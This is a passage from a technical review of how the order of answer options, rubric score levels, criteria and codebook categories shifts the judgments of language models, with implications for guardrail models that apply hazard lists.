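In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment of moving the correct answer, using much newer models. The table shows the difference in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the four positions. In one version the models answered directly, and in the other the prompt added "Let's think step by step".

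| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but the pattern is uneven when models answer directly. The largest Qwen model did worse than one with about a seventh of its parameters. Prompting models to write out their reasoning had a more consistent effect. It reduced the accuracy gap between positions in every model here except GPT-5.2, where the gap didn't change. Zheng and colleagues had found that the same kind of prompt helped GPT-3.5 Turbo little, so its value may depend on how well a model reasons. DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode, which writes a long chain of reasoning before the answer, was almost equally accurate across positions.

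Two changes to the prompt brought the bias back. Adding five worked examples raised the gap for Qwen3-1.7B from 15.3 to 56.9 points. Switching to other languages also widened the gap for many models, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic. A guardrail model that passes an order test in English could still fail in another language.

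Accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first. But when Li and colleagues hid the answer in one of 20 long documents, most models did best if that document was near the beginning or the end. A taxonomy with a paragraph describing each hazard resembles both tasks in some ways, so neither result shows which hazards would gain from their position.

These figures also average over thousands of questions, and individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared answers to 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test before and after shuffling the options. Frontier models changed 0.5–6.2% of their answers, and small models changed 25–30%. About as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

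That symmetry alone doesn't rule out position bias. Shuffling moves some correct answers into a favoured position and others out of it, so the gains and losses would roughly cancel. The models chose each of the five letters about equally often, which is better evidence against position bias. The small models were therefore unstable, but they showed no obvious bias towards any letter.

### Uncertain answers and long lists

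*Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarizes work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found that reordering options could change accuracy by roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark. They suggested that this happens when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested this idea with 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on), which is a balanced ordering. A model that always chooses the same content then chooses every letter equally often. Only the questions that flip can make the totals uneven, and this gives an exact formula:

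overall letter bias = flip rate × skew

The skew measures how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the option letters on the questions where it flips. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has the same overall bias, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.20. The bias score alone doesn't show that the first model is much less reliable.

The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.95. Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. When a question that flipped was compared with one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller difference in probability, typically about 85% of the time. Ok and colleagues measured this difference with the options in a single order, so their result avoids the circularity of Shi and colleagues' quality gap. It is still a correlation, and Ok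 and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty causes the flips.

Uncertainty may explain why a strong model can seem free of position bias and then show a lot of it. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to answer 400 legal questions after seeing only the options. It chose the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 12.2% when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. The model would usually have had better grounds for choosing if it had seen the questions.

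Models are more often uncertain when they choose from longer lists. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) counted a question as uncertain if the model gave its leading option a probability below 0.9. As the number of options grew from 2 to 20, the share of uncertain questions rose from 7% to 29% for Gemma 4 12B and from 7% to 24% for Qwen3-8B. Hazard taxonomies with 13 to 24 entries are towards the upper end of that range of list lengths or beyond it.

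The same paper tested five models fine-tuned to make quick decisions, most of them with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, shuffling the options changed between 31.4% and 54.9% of their answers. All five gave the same answer when the identical request was repeated, so random variation between runs does not explain these changes. Of the models tested in this line of research, these are probably the most similar to guardrail models in size and purpose. However, exam questions are harder than many moderation decisions, and a guardrail model should be much less uncertain about a clearly violent or clearly harmless message.

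### Models as survey respondents

Survey questions allow a more direct comparison with people. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions that differed in wording or order in ways known to affect human answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes the study and reports that the models generally did not reproduce the human patterns. Training on people's ratings of answers made models less sensitive to the changes that affect people, but more sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

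Other studies found order and label effects, but not consistently in the direction seen in people. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, cites several of these studies, including Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) and Rupprecht and colleagues (2025). The biases they found include preferences for the letter A, for other label tokens, and for later options (recency). *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, describes one study in which 43 models chose "A" too often even when the researchers randomized the order of the options. The human bias is not quite the same, because people tend to choose the first item on a printed card even if it has no letter.

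The size of the effect also differs between models and people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half of its samples from a small model, Phi-3-mini. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the average answer differed by about 0.20 between the two orders, which is 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. In nine of the ten human studies of rating scales described earlier, the difference was below 0.2 standard deviations. If people's answers have a standard deviation of about one point, the effect in those nine studies was less than a quarter as large as in the model.

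That result comes from one small model, and the researchers suspect that its size is part of the reason. A larger model can have a much weaker position preference. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave Claude scenarios about military escalation with five responses in random order. Claude chose the first response 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. The difference is small but statistically clear across 29,580 answers.

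### Where position bias comes from in a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the representation of every token using information from other tokens. In most language models, a rule called the causal mask limits this information to the token itself and earlier tokens. The model's representation of a hazard on a list can therefore reflect the hazards before it but not those after it.

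Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, gives early tokens an advantage that grows with each layer. For example, the first token contributes directly to the second and third. In the next layer, it also contributes to the third through the second, which now contains information from the first.

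The effect appears in an invented text of three tokens, where each token is assumed to divide its attention equally among the tokens it can see. The table shows how much each one contributes to the last token, which the model uses to predict what comes next.

| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
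| Two layers, half attention and half direct copy | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The second row shows the bias towards the start. Under the assumptions that Wu and colleagues made, the first token's share would approach 100% as layers were added. Real models don't behave this way, and *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Transformers also have residual connections, which copy each token's existing representation forward and add the result of attention to it. These connections preserve more of the recent tokens' influence, as the third row shows, so the beginning and end both have an advantage over the middle.

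Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average distance between theory and measurement was 0.09, versus 0.62 when the theory left out residual connections.

Position encodings, which tell a transformer where each token stands, can also favour recent text. One type reduces attention steadily with distance. For this type, Wu and colleagues calculated that a token's influence is greatest at a distance of about

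x = t / (eᵐ − 1)

where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the reduction. With m = 0.5, the peak is about 15 tokens back in a network of 10 layers and 31 tokens back in one of 20. More layers move the peak towards the beginning of the text, and a stronger reduction moves it towards the end. A more common type, rotary encoding, has a similar but weaker effect.

Training data also affects position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more strongly. When the match was always first or last in training, networks with position encodings did well at both ends and poorly in the middle. Ordinary text has similar patterns, such as introductions and conclusions that carry the main point. But data can't be the whole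 explanation, because Zheng and colleagues found that models from the same family, trained on the same data, preferred different option letters.

These theories describe positions in the whole prompt, and a hazard list is only part of it. In Llama Guard's prompt, the list comes after the task and before the conversation. An advantage for the beginning and end of the prompt would therefore favour the instructions over every hazard, but not necessarily the first hazard over the seventh.

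Label preferences need a separate explanation. Before a model considers what an option says, it already gives some labels a higher probability than others. Zheng and colleagues describe the combined result as

observed probability ∝ label preference × belief in the content

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.52 and the other 0.48 based on content, but also favours the letter A over B by 0.55 to 0.45. If the better option is A, it wins by 0.286 to 0.216. If it is B, it loses by 0.234 to 0.264. With beliefs of 0.90 and 0.10, the same label preference would change nothing. This model is simplified, but it accounts for the link between flips and uncertainty, and it is the basis of PriDe, a method for correcting the bias.

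### Which human explanations have a counterpart?

*Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) lists human response-order effects and the position and label biases of models as parallels. The results look alike, but models lack several of the human causes. A model doesn't get tired or bored, or want to finish early. Its attention step covers the whole list every time, so it can't stop at the first acceptable hazard as a hurried reader can. Models therefore have no direct equivalent of what survey researchers call satisficing.

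*GYROval* points out that the contrast between reading and listening doesn't carry over to models either. A model's full prompt stays available, so earlier options don't fade from memory as they do for people listening on the telephone. But position encodings can still give recent text more weight, which produces a similar recency effect.

The causal mask is a closer counterpart to Krosnick and Alwin's idea that early items become the standard for judging later ones. But a person can reconsider the first item after reading the rest, whereas a transformer's representation of that item doesn't change, and only tokens after the list can combine information from all of it. A model that writes out its reasoning produces more of these tokens before it answers, which may be why reasoning reduces position bias.

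Models resemble people most closely in that order matters more when a question is hard. Weaker models also change their answers more often than stronger ones when the options are reordered. A slight preference for a label or position is enough to cause this when a model finds two options almost equally likely, so the effect doesn't require a lack of effort.

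## Does the order of score levels and criteria change a rubric score?

A judge that scores a single text on a five-level rubric has to pick one option from a list, much as in a multiple-choice exam. The order of the levels could therefore affect the score, even though there is only one answer to judge. If the rubric has several criteria, they form a second list. Researchers have tested the order of both lists, mostly with judgments of writing quality rather than safety.

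### Ascending, descending and random levels

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report that when they used a model to score a financial advice assistant, adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. They then tested other changes to the scoring prompt, including reordering the score levels.

Their prompt contained one criterion, a description of each level from 1 to 5, a question and a response. The judge wrote feedback and then gave a whole-number score. The standard version listed the levels from 1 up to 5, and other versions listed them from 5 down to 1 or in random order. Each description kept its number, so a 4 meant the same thing in every version. (Reversing what the numbers mean is a different test.)

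Five models scored 5,421 responses from four datasets: BiGGen Bench, FLASK, MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench. The table gives each model's lowest and highest flip rates across the datasets, measured against its scores in the standard version. The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced the score numbers with the letters E to A.

| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters for numbers |
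|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.0–23.6% | 19.4–28.4% | 18.2–19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.9–27.5% | 30.9–39.1% | 17.8–26.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5–34.1% | 26.1–33.4% | 24.3–29.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 25.6–32.8% | 22.8–33.0% | 23.8–26.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.2–46.2% | 34.4–36.8% | 28.4–36.9% |

When the descending list changed one of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, the score moved by 1.2 points on average, so most changes were a single level.

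Changing the order sometimes improved a judge's accuracy and sometimes reduced it. On BiGGen Bench, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores rose from 0.567 with the ascending list to 0.584 with the descending list and 0.595 with the random one. On Vicuna Bench, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's scores and reference scores from GPT-4.1 fell from 0.664 with the ascending list to 0.550 with the descending list and 0.514 with the random one. Li and colleagues advise against random order because they expect it to harm every judge's accuracy, but GPT-4o did better with random than with ascending order on three of the four datasets.

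Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero so that scoring would be deterministic. They do not report rerunning identical prompts to check this, so these flip rates have no baseline for how often scores change when the order stays the same.

Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a judge's scores repeatable. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran identical scoring prompts twice at that setting. On BiGGen Bench, the second score differed from the first for 3% of responses with Gemma-4-31B, 6% with GPT-4o-mini, 11% with GPT-5.4 and 19% with GPT-5-mini. The earlier study used different judges and prompts, so these rates can't be subtracted from the flip rates in the table. But they show that a flip rate of 20% could be mostly due to order or mostly due to noise, depending on the judge.

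The flip rate for letters, in the last column, is probably a rough upper limit on the noise, because it reflects the random variation of any rerun plus any effect of the letters. For DeepSeek-V3, random order changed more scores than letters did on every dataset, by 11 to 15 percentage points, which suggests a real order effect. For GPT-4o on Vicuna Bench, descending order changed 20.0% of scores and letters changed 19.4%, so those flips may have little to do with order.

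### Every level at every position

Flip rates also don't show which position a judge is biased towards. In an ordinary ascending list, the last level is the highest score, so a judge that favours the last position looks the same as one that gives high scores in general.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, used a balanced set of orders to separate position bias from a judge's preference for certain scores. They scored each text under ten orders of the five levels: five rotations of the ascending list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five of the descending list. Each level therefore appeared in each position twice. Without position bias, even a judge that favors high scores would choose each position 20% of the time.

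This design also makes the missing baseline less of a problem, because random variation between a 3 and a 4 shouldn't produce a consistent lean towards one position, such as the last. In line with this, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 hardly changed the strength of the bias.

The researchers tested six open-weight models on four datasets: HANNA (short stories), SummEval (summaries of news articles), MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench. The table shows how often each model chose the score level listed first and the one listed last.

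| Judge | HANNA, first / last | SummEval, first / last | MT-Bench, first / last | Vicuna Bench, first / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% / 18.9% | 27.8% / 16.8% | 23.2% / 17.5% | 26.4% / 16.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% / 20.6% | 20.3% / 21.1% | 19.3% / 20.1% | 20.4% / 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% / 21.2% | 20.9% / 23.7% | 19.9% / 20.5% | 20.7% / 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% / 24.3% | 18.4% / 22.9% | 17.4% / 22.8% | 19.2% / 21.7% |
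| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% / 24.9% | 21.6% / 24.3% | 20.3% / 21.3% | 23.1% / 19.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% / 29.3% | 11.5% / 31.4% | 18.9% / 26.2% | 20.6% / 25.1% |

As with multiple-choice questions, the direction of the bias depends on the model. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position on all four datasets, Gemma-3-27B favoured the last, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last level nearly three times as often as the first. This preference should raise its scores on an ordinary ascending rubric and lower them on a descending one.

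Xu and colleagues describe the direction of each model's position bias as consistent across datasets, but Gemma-3-12B leaned towards the last position on HANNA and SummEval and towards the first on Vicuna Bench.

Eight of the ten orders would look strange in a real rubric, because they break the scale in the middle, as in 3-4-5-1-2. A judge may rely more on position when the list is confusing. The bias could therefore be smaller with an ordinary ascending or descending scale than in the table.

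### Two, three, five and nine levels

The researchers repeated the test with rubrics of 2, 3 and 9 levels. To compare them, they used Cramér's V, which is 0 when a judge chooses every position equally often and 1 when it always chooses the same one:

V = √( χ² / (N(n − 1)) )

Here n is the number of levels, N is the number of judgments, and χ² measures how far the choices are from an even spread.

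| Levels in the rubric | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.168 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.114 |
| 9 | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.158 | 0.220 |

In five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels. The sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, had its strongest bias with five levels.

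The two-level result is the most relevant to a judge that only answers "safe" or "unsafe". With two options, V is the difference between the shares of the two positions, so Gemma-3-27B's 0.172 means it chose one position about 59% of the time and the other 41%. Position bias persists with only two levels, and it got worse for most of these models.

The rise in bias at nine levels is partly an artefact of comparing different datasets. Xu and colleagues write that Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled between five and nine levels, from 0.114 to 0.220. But the first figure averages all four datasets, while the second covers only HANNA and SummEval. On those two datasets, the model's five-level figure works out at about 0.147, so the increase was closer to 50%.

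### The order of criteria

Many rubrics ask for several scores at once. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues listed all the criteria in one prompt and had the judge score each from 1 to 5. HANNA has six criteria: coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement, relevance and complexity. SummEval has four: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They again used a balanced set of orders, 12 for HANNA and 8 for SummEval, so that each criterion appeared in each position twice.

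They used an item-blocked Friedman test to check whether a criterion's score depended on its position. For example, the judge scored each story's coherence with that criterion listed first, second and so on down to sixth. The test ranks these scores within each story, then checks whether some positions tend to get higher ranks than others across all the stories. A good story might get a 5 for coherence in the first position and a 4 everywhere else, while a poor one gets a 2 and then 1s. Both would rank highest when coherence came first. Because the test compares each story only with itself, differences in quality between stories can't be mistaken for an effect of position.

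Position had a significant effect in 58 of the 60 tests (six judges times ten criteria), when chance alone would produce about three. The next table shows the gap, in points, between each criterion's highest and lowest average scores across positions.

| Judge | HANNA, average gap | HANNA, largest gap | SummEval, average gap | SummEval, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
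| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The average gap ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, and the largest for any criterion was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored the engagement of HANNA stories 0.52 points above its usual average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. An operator who flags every text with an average score of 3.5 or more would flag different texts depending on the criterion's position.

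A judge model that is barely affected by the order of score levels can still be affected by the order of criteria. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference for score levels based on their position, but moving a criterion within the rubric changed its average score by up to 0.54 points.

The two experiments used different prompts, which may have made the effect of criteria order larger. When testing score levels, the researchers asked for written feedback before the score. When testing criteria, they asked only for scores, and models that answer multiple-choice questions directly tend to show more position bias than those that reason first. Moving a criterion in the list also moved its score in the answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order in which criteria were listed from the effect of the order in which they were scored.

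### How often does the winner change?

Shifts of a few tenths of a point matter most when someone uses the scores to choose between texts. Suppose one answer scores 4.1 and another 4.0. If reordering the rubric lowers the first score by 0.2 but not the second, the ranking reverses. If both scores drop by 0.2, it stays the same. Whether a ranking changes therefore depends on how much the shift varies between texts, which the average shift doesn't measure.

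Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers or summaries for each prompt twice, once by average score over ten balanced orders of the score levels and once by average score over ten runs with the ordinary ascending list. The top-ranked candidate differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Both extremes came from GPT-OSS-20B, on MT-Bench and SummEval. Agreement between the full rankings, measured with Kendall's τ, was between 0.65 and 0.85. With four candidates and no ties, this means that an average of about 0.5 to 1 of the six pairs changed order per prompt.

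The researchers attribute these changes to order alone. Their results give reason to doubt this, because GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest position bias of the six judges but still changed its winner on 21% to 38% of prompts. They explain that individual texts respond differently to a new order, but ties and ordinary instability could also change the winner.

Ties are likely because of how the two rankings work. Xu and colleagues describe their judges as nearly deterministic at a temperature of zero. Ten runs of the same prompt would then give almost the same whole number each time, and several of the four candidates could easily share the top score. Averaging over ten different orders gives values such as 3.8 and 4.1, which separate them. If m candidates tie for first place in the fixed order and one of them wins after averaging, an arbitrary tie-break will have picked a different one with probability

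1 − 1/m

That probability is one half for two tied candidates and three-quarters for four. If two candidates tied for first on 30% of prompts, ties alone would change the winner on 15%, the bottom of the reported range. Reaching 41% this way would require two-way ties on 82% of prompts, or four-way ties on 55%. The researchers don't report how many ties occurred or how they broke them.

Such high rates are possible. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. Three of the four answers came from the same underlying model or a duplicate run of it, so ties were probably more common there than among the candidates in the ranking test. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment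 Distribution* (2025) also found that single scores often tie where averaged scores do not, and that these ties largely explain why single scores are worse at picking the better answer.

Instability between runs can also change the winner. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), Qwen3-32B compared pairs of MT-Bench conversations three times with identical prompts and gave the same verdict each time in only 61.3% of cases. That experiment used random sampling, which makes models less repeatable, but Kim and colleagues found instability in two of the judges from the ranking test even at a temperature of zero. When they reran the same prompt on SummEval, GPT-OSS-120B changed 22% of its scores and Qwen3.5-27B changed 19%. Averaging ten runs would remove much of this noise, though not always enough to settle a close contest.

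Order must account for some of the changed winners, since the balanced tests found clear position preferences in most of these judges. Their share is unknown because the researchers did not compare two separate rankings from the same fixed order. The 15–41% is better read as the effect of replacing one fixed order with an average over ten orders. Some of those changes also make no practical difference because they switch between two equally good answers.

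### From writing quality to checklists

Order matters most when a judge is uncertain. Criteria for story quality probably cause more uncertainty than clear-cut hazards do, because readers can reasonably disagree about how surprising or engaging a story is. Borderline hate speech or medical advice may also be harder to judge than a clear-cut hazard.

These studies are also limited by the models they tested. Xu and colleagues left out the latest closed models because of cost, and GPT-4o was the most capable closed model that Li and colleagues tested for rubric order. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* found that reordering had no significant effect on the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these models answered about 98% or more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so they were rarely uncertain.

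A test with medical checklists is closer to applying a hazard list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) used HealthBench, a dataset in which each medical conversation has its own list of criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Some criteria describe faults, such as inaccurate information, so marking one as met is much like finding a violation.

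The researchers limited each list to ten items and shuffled it five times. Four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters changed between 10% and 22% of their verdicts on individual items. Few checklists stayed the same, because one changed verdict counts as a change to the whole checklist. Qwen3-32B kept every verdict the same in 42% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 18%.

The same models changed more of their answers when they gave scores instead of yes/no verdicts. They changed 21–26% on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, and 27–40% on FLASK. Part of that difference is expected, since a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree.

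The HealthBench test set had only 50 conversations, and it is uncertain how often verdicts would have changed without reordering. The models gave the same verdict on repeated runs at least 98% of the time, which would mean that order caused most of the changed verdicts. But according to the researchers' discussion of limitations, that figure comes from items judged one at a time. A judge given ten items writes an analysis of each before moving to the next, so a chance difference in wording early on could affect every later verdict, even if the order stayed the same.

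## Does the order of categories in a codebook change the label?

A codebook is a set of category definitions and coding rules that social scientists use to label texts. Like a hazard taxonomy, it has many named categories whose definitions often overlap. Researchers who use a language model to label texts usually put the whole list of categories in one prompt, as Llama Guard does with its hazards.

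Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, first asked about one category per prompt. They stopped because this needed too much computing and a coder has to read all the categories to see the boundaries between them.

A coder usually has to give each text exactly one label, whereas a safety judge can cite several hazards or none. If a text fits two categories, the order of the list could determine which one the coder chooses.

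### Fifteen kinds of political event

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests this on political event coding, which turns news reports into records of who did what to whom. The model reads a passage with two marked actors and picks one of 15 labels for what the first does to the second, such as AGREE, AID, THREATEN, PROTEST or ASSAULT.

Some of the distinctions between categories are subtle. One example involves an Algerian activist's hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. The correct label is THREATEN if the activist announces the strike, PROTEST if it takes place, and YIELD if the activist ends it after negotiations.

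The codebook has two versions. The compact one gives a short definition for each label, and the enriched one adds examples and rules for categories that coders often confuse. Under one such rule, peacekeepers sent to help count as AID, not as MOBILIZE, the label for military moves short of force.

Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters labelled 312 passages with the codebook entries in their original order, reversed and shuffled. The names and definitions stayed the same. The table gives averages over the four models.

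| Prompt | Labels changed by reversal | Agreement across three orders (κ) | Accuracy in original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact codebook | 25.5% | 0.743 | 61.2% |
| Enriched codebook | 21.2% | 0.782 | 61.9% |
| Enriched codebook, step-by-step reasoning | 25.6% | 0.745 | 64.2% |
| One worked example per label, no definitions | 35.4% | 0.668 | 45.4% |

In the last row, only the list of allowed labels changed order. Even so, the models changed more than a third of their answers.

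The agreement figure is Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as the Krippendorff's alpha in the hate speech experiment:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Researchers would usually regard 0.78 as good agreement between human coders, but here each model is disagreeing with itself about the same rules.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help, although it had reduced position bias in most models on exam questions. He and colleagues note that the longer prompts can cause formatting errors and draw attention to misleading keywords.

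The researchers did not report a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt. The models always chose the most probable next token, which limits random variation but doesn't always eliminate it. In another version of the test, a search program gave the model only the codebook passages relevant to each text, so reordering the codebook left the prompt unchanged, and none of the labels changed. If the researchers ran the models again for each order, this result suggests that identical prompts gave identical labels and that order caused nearly all the changes in the table.

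### The labels moved, but accuracy did not fall

With the enriched codebook, accuracy was 61.9% in the original order, 62.5% in reverse and 64.0% when shuffled. These differences are small, and He and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

The figures do limit how much damage the reversal could have done. Let a be the share of labels that went from right to wrong, b the share that went from wrong to right, and c the share that went from one wrong label to another. Then

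a + b + c = 21.2%  and  b − a = 0.6%

Reversing the order of the categories changed at most 10.3% of labels from right to wrong and at most 10.9% from wrong to right. Both figures would be lower if any labels switched from one wrong category to another.

A switch from THREATEN to PROTEST still leaves the event on the conflict side of the codebook, just as a text can still be labeled unsafe when the model cites a different hazard. He and colleagues do not report how many labels changed from conflict to cooperation, but they ran a separate test on 253 examples in which those were the only two labels. Shuffling the enriched codebook changed 13.6% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.9%. Order can thus affect a two-way decision as well as the choice between similar categories.

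### Finding a definition is not enough

He et al. adapted their order test from Halterman and Keith, who ran it on BFRS, a dataset about political violence in Pakistan. Its codebook has 12 categories, including assassination, terrorism and riot. Halterman and Keith also studied American protests and party manifestos, but limited the order test to BFRS because only that codebook had the positive and negative examples needed for their full set of tests.

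In a comparison of labels under the original, reversed and shuffled codebooks, all four models tested were sensitive to the order of the categories. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters.

Three of the four models did well on simpler tests with the same codebook. They could usually name the category of a definition copied word for word from the prompt, and they could also label the codebook's own examples. This makes it less likely that the order effect came from a failure to find parts of the list. A model may locate every definition and still give them unequal weight when a new text could fit several.

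### Stance labels and rating scales

Shorter lists of labels show order effects too. Stance detection means classifying whether a text supports or opposes a claim, often with a neutral option. In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) tested three models on nine stance datasets with two to four labels each. They tried every label order and many wordings, such as "agree" and "disagree" or "pro" and "con".

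The main performance measure was macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's assignments to it that are correct with the share of its true cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

Reordering the labels changed the score by 0.015 to 0.158 on average, depending on the model and dataset. Averaged over the nine datasets, the change was about 0.02 for Flan-T5-xl, 0.05 for Llama 3 8B and 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues call the average influence limited, but reordering some sets of labels lowered the score much more. On one dataset with only two labels, the score could fall by more than 0.2.

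These are changes in overall performance, so they can't be compared directly with the 21.2% of labels that changed in event coding.

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten newer and larger models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. At a temperature of zero, reversing the order of the categories changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of ratings.

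The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, once with the scale reversed and twice with an identical prompt. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Reversed, temperature 0 | Identical prompt, temperature 0.7 | Reversed, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
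| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 6.0% | 18.5% |

Reversing the order changed significantly more ratings than repeating the same prompt did in six of the ten models. Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro were among the four without a significant difference. Wang and colleagues argue that those models still have a position bias, because a temperature of zero should remove random variation. But they did not repeat identical prompts at that setting, so some of the changes could still be noise.

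The reversal also changed what the numbers meant. In the usual order, 1 stood for very negative and 5 for very positive, and the reversed order swapped these meanings. A model that kept answering "5" because it favored that number would therefore have switched from very positive to very negative. In the rubric experiments, by contrast, each level kept its number when it moved.

There is some evidence that the usual meaning of a number affects how models apply a scale. When Wang and colleagues removed the line explaining the numbers from Qwen3-8B's prompt and left only the worked examples, the share of ratings changed by reversal rose by 48.8 percentage points, possibly because the model relied on the usual meaning of a high number. The 8.5–19.5% range is therefore best read as the combined effect of moving the labels and renumbering them.

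Codebooks often contain worked examples, and their order matters too. Each film-review prompt had 25 examples, and between 10% and 33% of ratings changed in at least one alternative order, though each rating had several chances to change because several orders were tested.

### Do boundary cases cause the changes?

Reordering multiple-choice options changed models' answers mostly when the models were uncertain between two options. If codebooks work the same way, most label changes should occur in texts that fit two categories about equally well, but the evidence for this is less direct.

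*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by Padolsey, the founding engineer of the Collective Intelligence Project, describes tests on about a dozen models. It reports that models changed their classification of the same ambiguous item nearly every time the prompt template or the category order changed. Some models had a "model sensitivity" of 100%.

The 100% figure combines the effects of changing the template, which alters the prompt's wording or layout, and changing the category order, which only rearranges the list. The templates could account for most of it. The figure also covers only ambiguous items, with no published sample size or comparison with clear items, so it can't show that ambiguity was the cause.

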